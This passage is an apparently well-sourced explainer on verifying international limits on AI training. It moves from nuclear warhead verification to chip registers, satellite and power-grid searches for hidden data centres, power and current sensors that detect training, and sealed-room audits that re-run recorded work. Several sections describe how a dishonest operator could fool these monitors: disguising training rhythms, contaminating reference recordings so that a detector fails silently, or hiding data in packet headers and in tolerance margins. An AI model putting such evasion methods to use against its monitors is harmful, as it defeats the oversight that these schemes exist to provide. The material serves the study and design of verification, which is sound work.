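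Before an inspection, the warhead's owner must certify that the box cannot leak secrets. The inspectors must authenticate it, which means confirming that it works as designed and that its readings are genuine. The owner usually keeps the box between visits and could alter it then. One remedy is to run it in an open mode on unclassified plutonium, so that everyone can see both the data and the answer, as scientists did when they demonstrated the Russian system at Sarov in 2009. An American team bought ordinary commercial parts without disclosing their purpose and chose among them at random, which made it harder for anyone to plant an altered part. The team also replaced the battery-powered clock with two weak radioactive sources that decay at different rates.

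*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) suggests that nobody may ever satisfactorily prove that an electronic barrier has no hidden functions. American scientists demonstrated a barrier to Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000, Britain and Norway tried one on a mock bomb, and a Chinese weapons institute completed its own in 2011. Negotiators had planned to use attribute tests at Russia's Mayak storage site, but Russia decided to store only plutonium that it had already converted into unclassified shapes.

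Template tests are harder to cheat. Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System reduces an object's gamma radiation to 16 numbers and compares them with those of a reference object. Technicians at the American Pantex plant have used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in containers (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*). That use has been regular, but one government owned both the detector and the plutonium.

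When the states are rivals, the template is itself a secret that someone has to store. Inspectors must also be sure that the reference warhead is real. They could choose one at random from a missile on active duty, since a state presumably would not defend itself with dummies, but they would then have to make sure nobody swapped it.

### Comparing warheads without recording their secrets

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a template test that never records the secret. The test is based on the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It uses a neutron beam and an array of detectors that add up the neutrons they register.

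1. Both sides agree on a total count for each detector, say 1,200.
2. In private, the owner measures how many neutrons reach each detector through a warhead of the declared type. Suppose that one detector registers 400.
3. Still in private, the owner exposes that detector to the beam until it already holds a count of 800, and preloads the others in the same way. It prepares one such array for each warhead.
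4. The inspector decides at random which array goes behind which warhead, including the reference warhead.
5. The beam passes through each warhead onto its array, and both sides read the totals.

If the warheads are identical, every detector shows about 1,200, the same as with no warhead in the way. The inspector could have predicted this, so he learns nothing about the design. He learns nothing from the random variation either, because the preloaded count varies as well as the new one. The total therefore typically varies by about its square root, or 35, whatever the warhead looks like.

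A cheating owner could preload the arrays to match its fakes, which is why the inspector assigns them at random. Suppose the owner presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference warhead, with nine arrays that match the fakes and one that matches the reference. The deception works only if the one genuine array lands on the reference, or if the test misses the mismatch. With n warheads in all, and a probability β of missing a mismatch, the chance of escape is at most:

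1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

For ten warheads and a β of 0.1, this is 19%, and a second round cuts it to about 4%. An owner who is caught cheating also reveals secrets, because the mismatch leaves part of an image on the detectors.

The method needs no electronics behind the warhead. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built it with tubes of gel in which neutrons turn tiny droplets into visible bubbles. Both sides can count the bubbles, and inspectors can take spare tubes home to test.

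Philippe and colleagues used patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes, hidden under a metal hood, in place of warheads. When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the seven detectors recorded only ordinary noise. When the experimenters reversed the pattern, or added or removed a steel cube, the probability of so large a discrepancy arising by chance was below one in a quadrillion. Swapping one steel cube for an aluminium one was harder to detect, with a probability of about 1 in 77, so inspectors would have wanted to repeat the test. The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

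A fake made from well-chosen materials can pass the original test because it blocks neutrons much as a warhead does. Vavrek and colleagues tested an alternative, developed at MIT, that can tell isotopes apart. A beam of high-energy photons passes through the object and then through a foil whose composition the owner keeps secret. Each isotope absorbs photons at its own energies, so the light the foil re-emits depends on what both the object and the foil are made of. Inspectors who don't know the foil's composition therefore cannot easily work out the object's.

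Vavrek and colleagues used depleted uranium as a stand-in for a warhead and set the alarm threshold at a difference of three standard deviations from the reference. Fakes made of lead differed by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, a half-lead fake by 4.6 and a genuine copy by 1.7. Each measurement took about an hour. Real warheads are thicker and would take far longer on the same equipment, though the team estimates that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million could test most designs in under an hour. The method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because inspectors see more than a yes or no.

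Neither experiment used a real warhead, and both methods still depend on an authentic reference.

### From warheads to chips

Parts of this record carry over well to computing. A state could declare and tag its AI chips, as New START required for missiles, and let inspectors check a random few. The two sides could agree on simple instruments in advance. A sealed power meter that reported only "training" or "not training" would be an information barrier, so the host would have to certify it and the inspectors would have to authenticate it, as with nuclear instruments. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on AI chips would be no harder than the work nuclear inspectors have already done. That depends on engineers developing secure ways to check the chips without exposing users' data, which did not exist when Baker wrote.

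A limit on training compute is more like an attribute test than a template. Warheads of one type are nearly identical, so inspectors can compare the rest with one genuine example, but there is no reference training run that all permitted runs should match. A compute threshold also has the same weakness as the 2-kilogram rule, because a state knows exactly how large a run it can hide by staying below the threshold.

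Occasional inspections work less well for chips than for warheads. Inspectors can count warheads, and an extra one they find on a missile was almost certainly there the day before, whereas a chip can do permitted work one minute and forbidden work the next. Eighteen one-day visits would cover about 5% of a year, and a data centre's operators could save a forbidden run, load a customer-service model before the inspectors reached the machines, and resume the run after they left.

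One solution would be to copy the first START treaty and count every chip as though it always did the most dangerous work it could. For a company that mostly answers customers' queries, this could overstate the dangerous work far more than START's counting did for weapons. The closer precedent is Votkinsk, the Soviet missile factory where American inspectors stayed at the gate from 1988 until START expired in 2009, checking what came out. Verifying computation would similarly require continuous monitoring of the chips' electricity use and network traffic, or of records of their work.

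## Counting chips and measuring their use from outside

The American inspectors at Votkinsk knew which factory to watch. A state that wants to monitor a rival's chips in the same way must find them first, because even a perfect power meter in a declared data centre cannot detect chips in an undeclared one.

### Tracing chips from factory to building

AI chip production depends on a few companies. TSMC manufactures most of the advanced processors, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these processors need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* outlines a regime in which inspectors follow each new chip from fabrication to its installation in a monitored building, and any factory they cannot monitor has to stop production. According to the paper, a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for the next few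 years because such plants are large and complex.

States would have to declare the millions of chips that companies have already sold. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, mainly to confirm that no declared chip leaves its site. The inspectors don't need to know what the chips are running or check every chip. If 1% of the chips on a register were missing from their racks, inspectors who looked for 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors might also verify chips' locations remotely, by measuring how quickly the chips respond to distant servers, if nobody could extract the secret keys inside them.

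None of these checks can find a chip that never entered the register, so investigators would also need sales records. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing customs data with the known needs of declared sites and requiring banks to report unusually large hardware purchases. The closest precedent is the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks foreign buyers of American defence equipment before and after shipment. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smugglers are probably bringing large volumes of AI chips into China, and that existing laws make detailed data hard to collect.

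### Where the 99% figure comes from

The most optimistic estimate of how many chips a register could cover is that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare. The estimate comes from Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the agreement but does not predict it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report the estimate, made by Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the project, in their summary of a podcast interview with him. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

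Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the same team's slightly different estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these chips are in giant data centres that use whole power plants' worth of electricity, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

Public evidence falls well short of either figure. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, researchers at Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. They traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to a company, but could identify the buildings housing the chips for only 15%. Of the 4.5 million chips they could not trace to a company, they attributed 1.12 million to China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its list of more than 500 systems covered 10–20% of the world's capacity.

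These numbers are compatible with Plan A, because Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large, visible sites, whereas governments could demand sales ledgers. Computing power is also very concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five data centres with the most computing power together have the equivalent of about 4.9 million H100s. A figure near 99% is therefore plausible if both governments cooperate fully, but it is a forecast, since nobody has yet made such a count.

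If 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips stayed hidden, those roughly 300,000 chips could still do about 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, assuming each performed like an H100 at the rates in the earlier worked example. That is roughly twice what Grok 4 required. Kokotajlo argues that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This is reassuring if the main fear is that a cheat will take the lead, but less so under a fixed ceiling, which a hidden project could break while remaining far behind.

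A worldwide percentage also doesn't show where the missing chips are. If all 300,000 were in China, they would equal more than a quarter of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to the country.

### Looking for hidden sites

A state can search for undeclared data centres by satellite without asking permission. Researchers already combine satellite images with news reports, building permits and company disclosures, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. The images are a useful check on the documents, since FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that official timelines and permits for a site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis did not always match the construction visible from above.

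Cooling equipment is the most recognisable feature of a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It occupies a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which few ordinary buildings of that size have. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

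Smaller sites still need electricity. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates what a utility could find in the United States. He starts with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that a draft treaty from MIRI would leave unregistered. With cooling, it draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households. Roughly 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use about that much or more on average, so a building's total power use alone would leave too many suspects.

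A building's pattern of electricity use narrows the search. Parshall divides each building's average load by its peak load, which gives about 0.5 for a typical business that closes at night and close to 1 for chips that train around the clock. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly ratio above 0.9. Utilities have found hidden loads of similar size before. In British Columbia, about 4,000 hidden cannabis farms were stealing electricity at the height of the problem, each using an estimated 20–40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each branch of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

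A cluster that draws its power through a much larger customer's meter would not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is comparable to the roughly 30,000 that the American workplace-safety regulator makes each year. The search is much easier if a state puts a large run in one place. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP over two years would need about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide that.

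Parshall is mainly concerned with private companies evading their own government, and he leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. A government hiding its own project could alter the utility's records. For an agreement between rivals, this method would be far stronger if the verifying state had its own meters on the network.

Informants may be the best source on a well-concealed site. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. They also propose regular in-person interviews, in case an employer blocks other contact. But a small site has few employees who could become informants.

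### Why training and inference look different

Once the verifying state knows where the chips are, it has to find out what kind of work they do. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results before starting the next step. They use more power while calculating than while communicating, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

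Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. Because the rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research for tracking drifting signals. In simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

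They also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked, evading detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter would still detect at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small real training runs, the disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result, although better tuning reduced this to 81% for one version. False alarms are a bigger weakness, because the method detects a rhythm rather than training itself. In a separate test, detectors mistook five kinds of non-training load with a similar cycle for training at least 97% of the time.

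A sensor on an individual chip gives much more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current-sensing coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

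The clearest sign of training is the weight update. The chip's current dips briefly during the update, probably because the update's speed depends on how fast the chip can move data through memory. Inference doesn't update the weights, so it doesn't produce this dip. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training, each of which slowed it considerably. Their improved classifier detected at least 99% of the training disguised in three of these ways and 48–88% of the training disguised in the fourth. A rule that looked for the dip raised detection of the fourth kind to at least 98%. Software on the chip can also report power use, but the operator controls that software and could falsify the readings.

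Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so an infrared image can indicate that a large computer is running and roughly how large it is. Heat is less informative about the type of work, because a building's cooling system would probably smooth out changes that last only a second.

Training and answering users produce different network traffic because chips that train together must share their adjustments to the weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one full set of adjustments in 16-bit numbers is about 810 gigabytes, while a chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes of text. A device could detect this difference by measuring the volume of traffic, without reading its contents. Scher and Thiergart would also restrict the connections themselves. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside, which could carry answers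 but would be too slow for efficient training across groups.

Newer training methods weaken this signal. Each group of chips can train its own copy of the model and exchange adjustments with the other groups only occasionally. MIRI's draft treaty uses a connection speed of 25 gigabits per second to help decide whether chips count as one cluster. Sending 810 gigabytes of adjustments at that speed takes more than four minutes, which is too slow for a run that shares them every second but not for one that shares them a few times a day. Parshall finds that the limit does little to hinder evaders, except those using the smallest clusters.

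### Why total energy is a weak limit

A site's total electricity use can be converted into an estimate of the FLOP it ran. Wasil and colleagues thought this could give a reasonable approximation, though perhaps one good enough to reveal only large violations. It works poorly against a dishonest operator, because the energy used per arithmetic operation varies so much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an Nvidia A100, with most of the difference due to the number format.

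They derived an upper limit, β, on the hidden work that an energy total cannot rule out. It is a fraction of the work the chip could do if it ran the declared number format at full speed throughout:

β = the smaller of (s × h + b) and γ × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The first expression is the limit that energy sets on hidden work. The verifying state must allow for the declared work using a lot of energy, and if it used less, the operator can use the difference for hidden work. This allowance grows with h at a rate s, and b is a similar allowance for uncertainty about an idle chip's power use. The second expression is the limit set by time, since hidden work must fit into the remaining capacity. The factor γ is how much faster the hidden work's number format runs.

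When the declared work used 16-bit numbers and the hidden work 8-bit ones, s was about 2.14, b about 0.26 and γ was 2. The two limits are then equal at an h of 0.42, where β reaches its worst case of 1.16. An energy total therefore could not rule out more hidden work than the chip could have done in the declared format. The bound is cautious, and it may be that no real schedule reaches it, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41.

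If the A100 result carried over to the earlier cluster of 10,000 H100s, a fraction of 0.41 would be about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the EU's threshold. Under the strictest conditions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, which include re-running the declared work to measure its energy use, β fell to 0.059. A state could then hide about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the same cluster, half the threshold.

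### Kimpson's test of declared work

Most detectors learn from examples of forbidden training, so they may miss training disguised in a way nobody anticipated. In November 2026, Tom Kimpson tested an alternative in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He trained a detector only on examples of permitted work and had it flag everything else.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, again with a coil around its power supply. During 62 runs, the chip trained a small language model with 168 million weights, used it for inference, ran non-AI programs or sat idle. He fitted the detector to recordings of three permitted activities: reading prompts, generating text and doing nothing. The detector scored each five-second window by how easily repeated random divisions of the data separated it from the rest, so unusual windows scored higher. He then set the alarm threshold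 so that 5% of the windows in other recordings of permitted work scored above it.

On recordings Kimpson had made while developing the method, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. He reserved a separate day for testing the detector as a continuous monitor, which examined a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong.

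On the test day, the operator tried to hide episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, by alternating them with permitted inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The 188 detections include 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already active.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, at a time when the chip was idle. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for only about 28 minutes, which is too short to establish a low false-alarm rate for inference. Kimpson's statistical upper limit on that rate is 6.3 an hour. A conventional classifier that had learned from examples of training on the same chip also caught all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the same 28 minutes.

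An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. An operator would therefore have to declare every kind of work, including non-AI work.

### How the check fails silently

The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference recordings of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the omission is usually obvious. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

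A dishonest operator could instead run forbidden training while the inspectors were recording. If the recordings used to set the threshold include that training, the threshold rises. The threshold is the score that only 5% of the recorded windows exceed, so once training makes up about 5% of them, the threshold reaches the scores typical of training, and later training no longer exceeds it. Permitted work scores lower still, so the monitor raises no alarms and appears to be working. If the examples that define permitted work include the forbidden training, the detector treats such training as normal.

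An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson included idle time in the recordings that set the threshold but not in the examples of permitted work, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

Inspectors can test for this by openly running some training and checking that the monitor flags it. After the honest mistake, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of training windows, so the fault was clear. But when the threshold recordings contained just enough training to hide the best-disguised run, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so a test with ordinary training would miss the fault. The test therefore has to use training that resembles permitted work as closely as a cheat's would.

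Warhead inspectors have the same difficulty authenticating a reference warhead. Kimpson recommends that the verifying state witness the recordings and spread them over several sessions, because a reference recorded in a single session flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. Witnesses would need some way to confirm what the chip was running, so even a sensor that never reads the computation's contents may require a more intrusive visit at the start.

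### What the signals give away

| Signal | What a rival could learn besides compliance |
|---|---|
| Chip register | Where the state's computing power is, and which sites to attack or sabotage |
| Electricity-grid records | When factories and military bases are busy, including those with no AI chips |
| Power use of a whole data centre | How heavily the site is working, when it fails and how long each training step takes |
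| Current at a single chip | Possibly the design of the model and even its weights |
| Volume of network traffic | How much customers use a service, and how the developer divides work among chips |

The sensor on the chip is the most dangerous because it takes ten million readings a second and could collect secrets for its owner. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered the designs and weights of neural networks from physical signals such as electromagnetic emissions. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a model had processed it.

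Some of that detail is unnecessary. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier performed almost as well when they reduced the number of readings 256-fold. The two states could agree on a slower instrument behind an information barrier. Even if its readings were enough to detect training, the states would still need evidence that those readings did not reveal the model.

### From one chip to a data centre

None of these experiments measured a working data centre whose operator was trying to hide a training run. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre's power use and had to assume how strongly inference would make it fluctuate. The equipment that delivers electricity could also blur the signal. In their simulations, detection fell to roughly half when this equipment suppressed fluctuations at about the rhythm of training.

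Kimpson's own recordings came from one chip, one small model and a short list of permitted activities. A commercial data centre runs many models under constantly changing demand, and he did not test how large a reference such a centre would need. He also did not include the disguise that had worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier.

More chips would produce more false alarms. One alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate a cluster of 10,000 would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could monitor a random sample instead, because a large run has to use many chips. If a hidden run occupied a tenth of the cluster, 50 randomly placed sensors would have a 99.5% chance of covering at least one of its chips, and they would produce about six false alarms an hour. However, the operator could see which cables had sensors and run the training on other chips.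 The inspectors would have to move the sensors without warning, or fit one to every chip and keep secret which ones they were reading.

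## Recording work and re-running samples of it

A sensor on a power cable can show that a chip is training, but not whether an operator has reported one long training run as two short ones. To check that, the verifying state needs records of the work itself. The inspected state could keep these records in its own building, give the verifying state a seal for each one, and later let it test a few of them by rerunning the recorded work.

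The seal is a commitment, which engineers usually make with a hash function. A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly recover a file from its hash or make a second file with the same hash. A state can therefore hand over the hash of a record while keeping the record secret, and if it later changes the record, the hash will no longer match.

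### Shavit's weight snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the earliest of these designs for AI training. Control software built into each chip would pause the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in the paper's example, and copy whatever part of the model's weights was in the chip's memory. The owner would store the copy, and the chip would store only a hash of it. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy.

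The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run. It would contain the settings, the data in the order the model processed it, and copies of all the weights at regular intervals, known as checkpoints. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, they ask for the transcript that led to those weights. They test it by starting from one checkpoint, repeating the next k updates with the recorded data, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint:

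‖W′ − W‖ < ε

W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the one the re-run produced, and ε is the largest difference the inspectors will accept. They re-run only a few segments, because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. The re-runs would take place in a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both states trust and that has no outside connection.

Inspectors would also have to examine some chips for tampering. Suppose the limit is about 10²⁵ FLOP and an owner of 100,000 chips does a run at least twice that size. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days after it ends, inspectors would need to examine 771 of the owner's chips a year. If the limit were about 13 times higher, they would need to examine only 60 a year, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could enforce the lower limit worldwide,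 fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. That estimate assumed 10 million chips, about half the number that Epoch AI has since counted.

Shavit presented the design as a list of unsolved problems. The hardest is forgery, since researchers have already faked transcripts in a related scheme. A cheat could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Every segment would pass the test, because the only false claim is that each run began from scratch. Shavit's remedy is to make every run start from random weights generated by a known formula, so inspectors can check the starting point. Owners could also commit to their data before training begins. That is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the data comes from the model's own attempts at tasks and so does not exist in advance.

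The design also relies on security features that many chips already sold lack, and a government could press a chipmaker to add a way to switch off the recording. Later designs avoid relying on the chips by recording the traffic on the cables outside them.

### One audit from start to finish

In Cankaya's 2026 system design from MIRI, a network tap sits on the cables that connect a group of servers to the outside world. Suppose an operator declares that a few hundred chips are answering customers' questions with an approved model. An audit of one answer would go as follows.

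1. The question arrives and the answer leaves over the same cable. The operator adds an entry to a manifest, which is its list of claims about what the chips did, and notes which stretch of traffic contains this question and answer.
2. The tap copies everything on the cable, divides it into groups of packets and hashes each group. It does not distinguish a customer's question from a software update.
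3. A glass splitter sends the hashes to both states. Each notes when they arrive, and the operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. The operator is now committed to this record.
4. Weeks later, the verifying state picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed room inside the operator's data centre.
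5. The operator feeds the matching traffic, manifest entries and technical settings into the room. Computers there hash the traffic again and compare the result with the commitment.
6. The computers put the question to the declared model and compare its answer with the recorded one. They also check the agreed rule, for example that the work was inference.
7. Each state has its own computer in the room. If the computers reach the same verdict, "match" or "no match" leaves the room over a link that both states can watch.

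After a match, the verifying state receives only the hashes it picked. After a mismatch, the result can point to the hashes of the suspicious data but does not include the data itself. If the agreement limits only scale, checks in the room have to confirm only the kind of work and the number of FLOP claimed in each record, and re-running a job can establish both.

An operator fails the audit outright if it cannot produce traffic that matches a hash. If the re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the model, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the two states' computers disagree, nothing leaves the room, and the states investigate.

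A mismatch does not show whether the operator cheated or the system had a fault. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifying state treated every fault as a violation, but that an operator could disguise cheating as a fault if the state routinely excused faults. The states would therefore need to learn the system's typical faults in advance and agree on how much more the operator must disclose at each stage of an investigation. Cankaya does not specify the details of that procedure.

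Faults can also leak secrets. The verifying state could program its computer to give a wrong verdict when the answer to some question about the contents was "yes", so that the blocked result revealed the answer. Each such fault reveals only one bit, but the states would have to agree on how many to tolerate.

### Which state trusts which component

Cankaya advises against trying to build a chip that both states could trust. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each state trusts its own computers, and both can inspect the simple parts that connect them.

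| Component | Who relies on it | What protects the other state |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | The verifying state, to record all traffic | The inspected state recomputes every hash that leaves the tap |
| Glass splitters and one-way links | Both | They contain no processors, and either state can take samples to a laboratory |
| Gateway that re-sends outgoing signals | The inspected state, to remove hidden messages | The verifying state receives a copy of what the gateway sent |
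| Each state's computer in the sealed room | The state that supplied it | A result leaves only if the computers agree |
| Fast chips that do the re-running | Neither | They receive the question but not the recorded answer, so they cannot simply copy it |
| Guards, cameras and cable checks | Both | Guards from different backgrounds watch one another |

The room would also contain a third computer, trusted by a third party. All three need different hardware and software, because a shared flaw could corrupt every verdict in the same way.

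*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a detailed design for the tap. The main danger is that an operator could run a forbidden job and hide the results in permitted traffic. The operator could encode them in packet header fields that software can fill with almost any number, or in the gaps between packets. The tap therefore overwrites those fields with random numbers and evens out the timing.

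If either state chose the random numbers, it could hide a message in them. Each state's device therefore commits to its own number, then both reveal their numbers and the protocol combines them. Neither state can steer the result, because each had to fix its number before seeing the other's. The designers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

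A tap on the outside cables makes it harder to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, provided they cannot leave another way, but it does not prevent the work itself. Cankaya considers radio signals and power lines the most serious alternative routes, and thinks engineers could realistically hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending the 810 gigabytes of weights in a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take more than 200 years.

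The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because the verifying state's computer handles secrets there and leaking even a few bits could matter. But the room might hold only three racks of servers, so it would be easier to guard than a whole data centre.

The design still requires foreign inspectors inside the building to confirm that every cable passes through a tap, monitor who touches the equipment, and take random parts away for examination. The inspectors would see the layout of the site but not the models, so the design reduces what the inspected state reveals but does not eliminate it.

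### How many records to check

Suppose that a fraction f of the records is false. A record picked at random is true with probability 1 − f. If inspectors make k independent picks, the chance that they miss every false record is:

(1 − f)^k

If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 500 at random, they have about a 99.3% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 500 checks work as well for a billion records as for a hundred thousand. Inspectors need roughly 3/f checks for a 95% chance of detection, so 300 were enough for the chip register with 1% of its chips missing. They would need 3,000 if only 0.1% of the records were false.

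The larger the operator, the smaller the share of its work a hidden run takes up, and the more checks inspectors need to find it. On the earlier cluster of 10,000 chips, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take up 29% of 100 days' work, and ten checks would have a 97% chance of finding part of it. For a company with 1.7 million H100s, the same run would take up 0.17% of the work, and inspectors would need about 1,800 checks for a 95% chance.

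These calculations assume that every record covers the same amount of computation. If a cheat put a whole forbidden run into one of 10,000 records, 500 checks would have only a 5% chance of including it. Inspectors would have to limit the size of records or choose among them in proportion to the chip-hours they cover.

The choice of records must be unpredictable, like the choice of missiles under New START, so the verifying state must choose only after the operator has committed to the records.

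The formula also assumes complete recording. If a tenth of the chips send their traffic through an untapped cable, no number of checks will find what they did, because that work is not in the records. To address this, Cankaya suggests that the verifying state also fill a machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model. To confirm that the data is still there, the state then demands pieces of it within a deadline too short for the machine to fetch them from elsewhere. Filling the fast memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives would take hours.

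A re-run may also fail to expose a false record. If it succeeds only half the time, the chance of detecting no false records in the first example rises from 0.7% to about 8%. Innocent faults can also cause false alarms. If one true record in a thousand fails to match when re-run, 500 checks of an honest operator have a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Even with these complications, sampling favours the verifying state, because a government secretly breaking an agreement has to escape detection in every audit. Cankaya draws on work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a party has no incentive to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. For an audited site, the sampling formula gives the detection probability in Coe and Vaynman's model, and inspectors can raise it by checking more records without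 seeing any more of their contents.

### Why a second run can give a different answer

Re-running is a reliable test only if honest work gives the same result twice. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 after each addition and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds up to 1,001.

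An AI chip adds thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests it is processing together. A different order can change the sum slightly. Even a tiny change can alter which word a model picks next, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Requiring re-runs to match the original exactly could burden honest operators, because a single component that varies between runs is enough to prevent a match. That component could be a mathematical library, a custom program or the system that feeds in data. Some vendors do not publish their code, so operators cannot fix it. Developers also change their own code constantly, and any update might alter the results. If monitored chips became slow or awkward to use, operators would have an incentive to keep their most valuable work on unmonitored ones.

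Cankaya replies that the operator only has to avoid calculations whose order depends on which part happens to finish first, and record five facts:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together

Only the last of these, a single number, changes during inference. With this information, a different kind of computer can imitate the original order of addition, so nobody has to rewrite the vendor's software. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a language model with four billion weights.

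This is a good answer for inference, though it comes from a small model and an emulator that Cankaya did not design for speed. It also means the sealed room must keep every software version an operator has used, for as long as inspectors can ask about old records.

The states could instead accept small differences, as Shavit does with ε, but a cheat could then hide information within the margin they allow. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, current prototypes for inference leave about 1% of a server's output unexplained, and the margin would have to fall below 0.01% for this check alone to slow secret training substantially. If a rack of servers sent out 100 kilobytes a second, a 1% margin could hide 8.6 gigabytes over 100 days, and a 0.01% margin could hide 86 megabytes. No demonstration had got below 0.01% when the article appeared, but a later addition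 described re-running outputs as probably workable.

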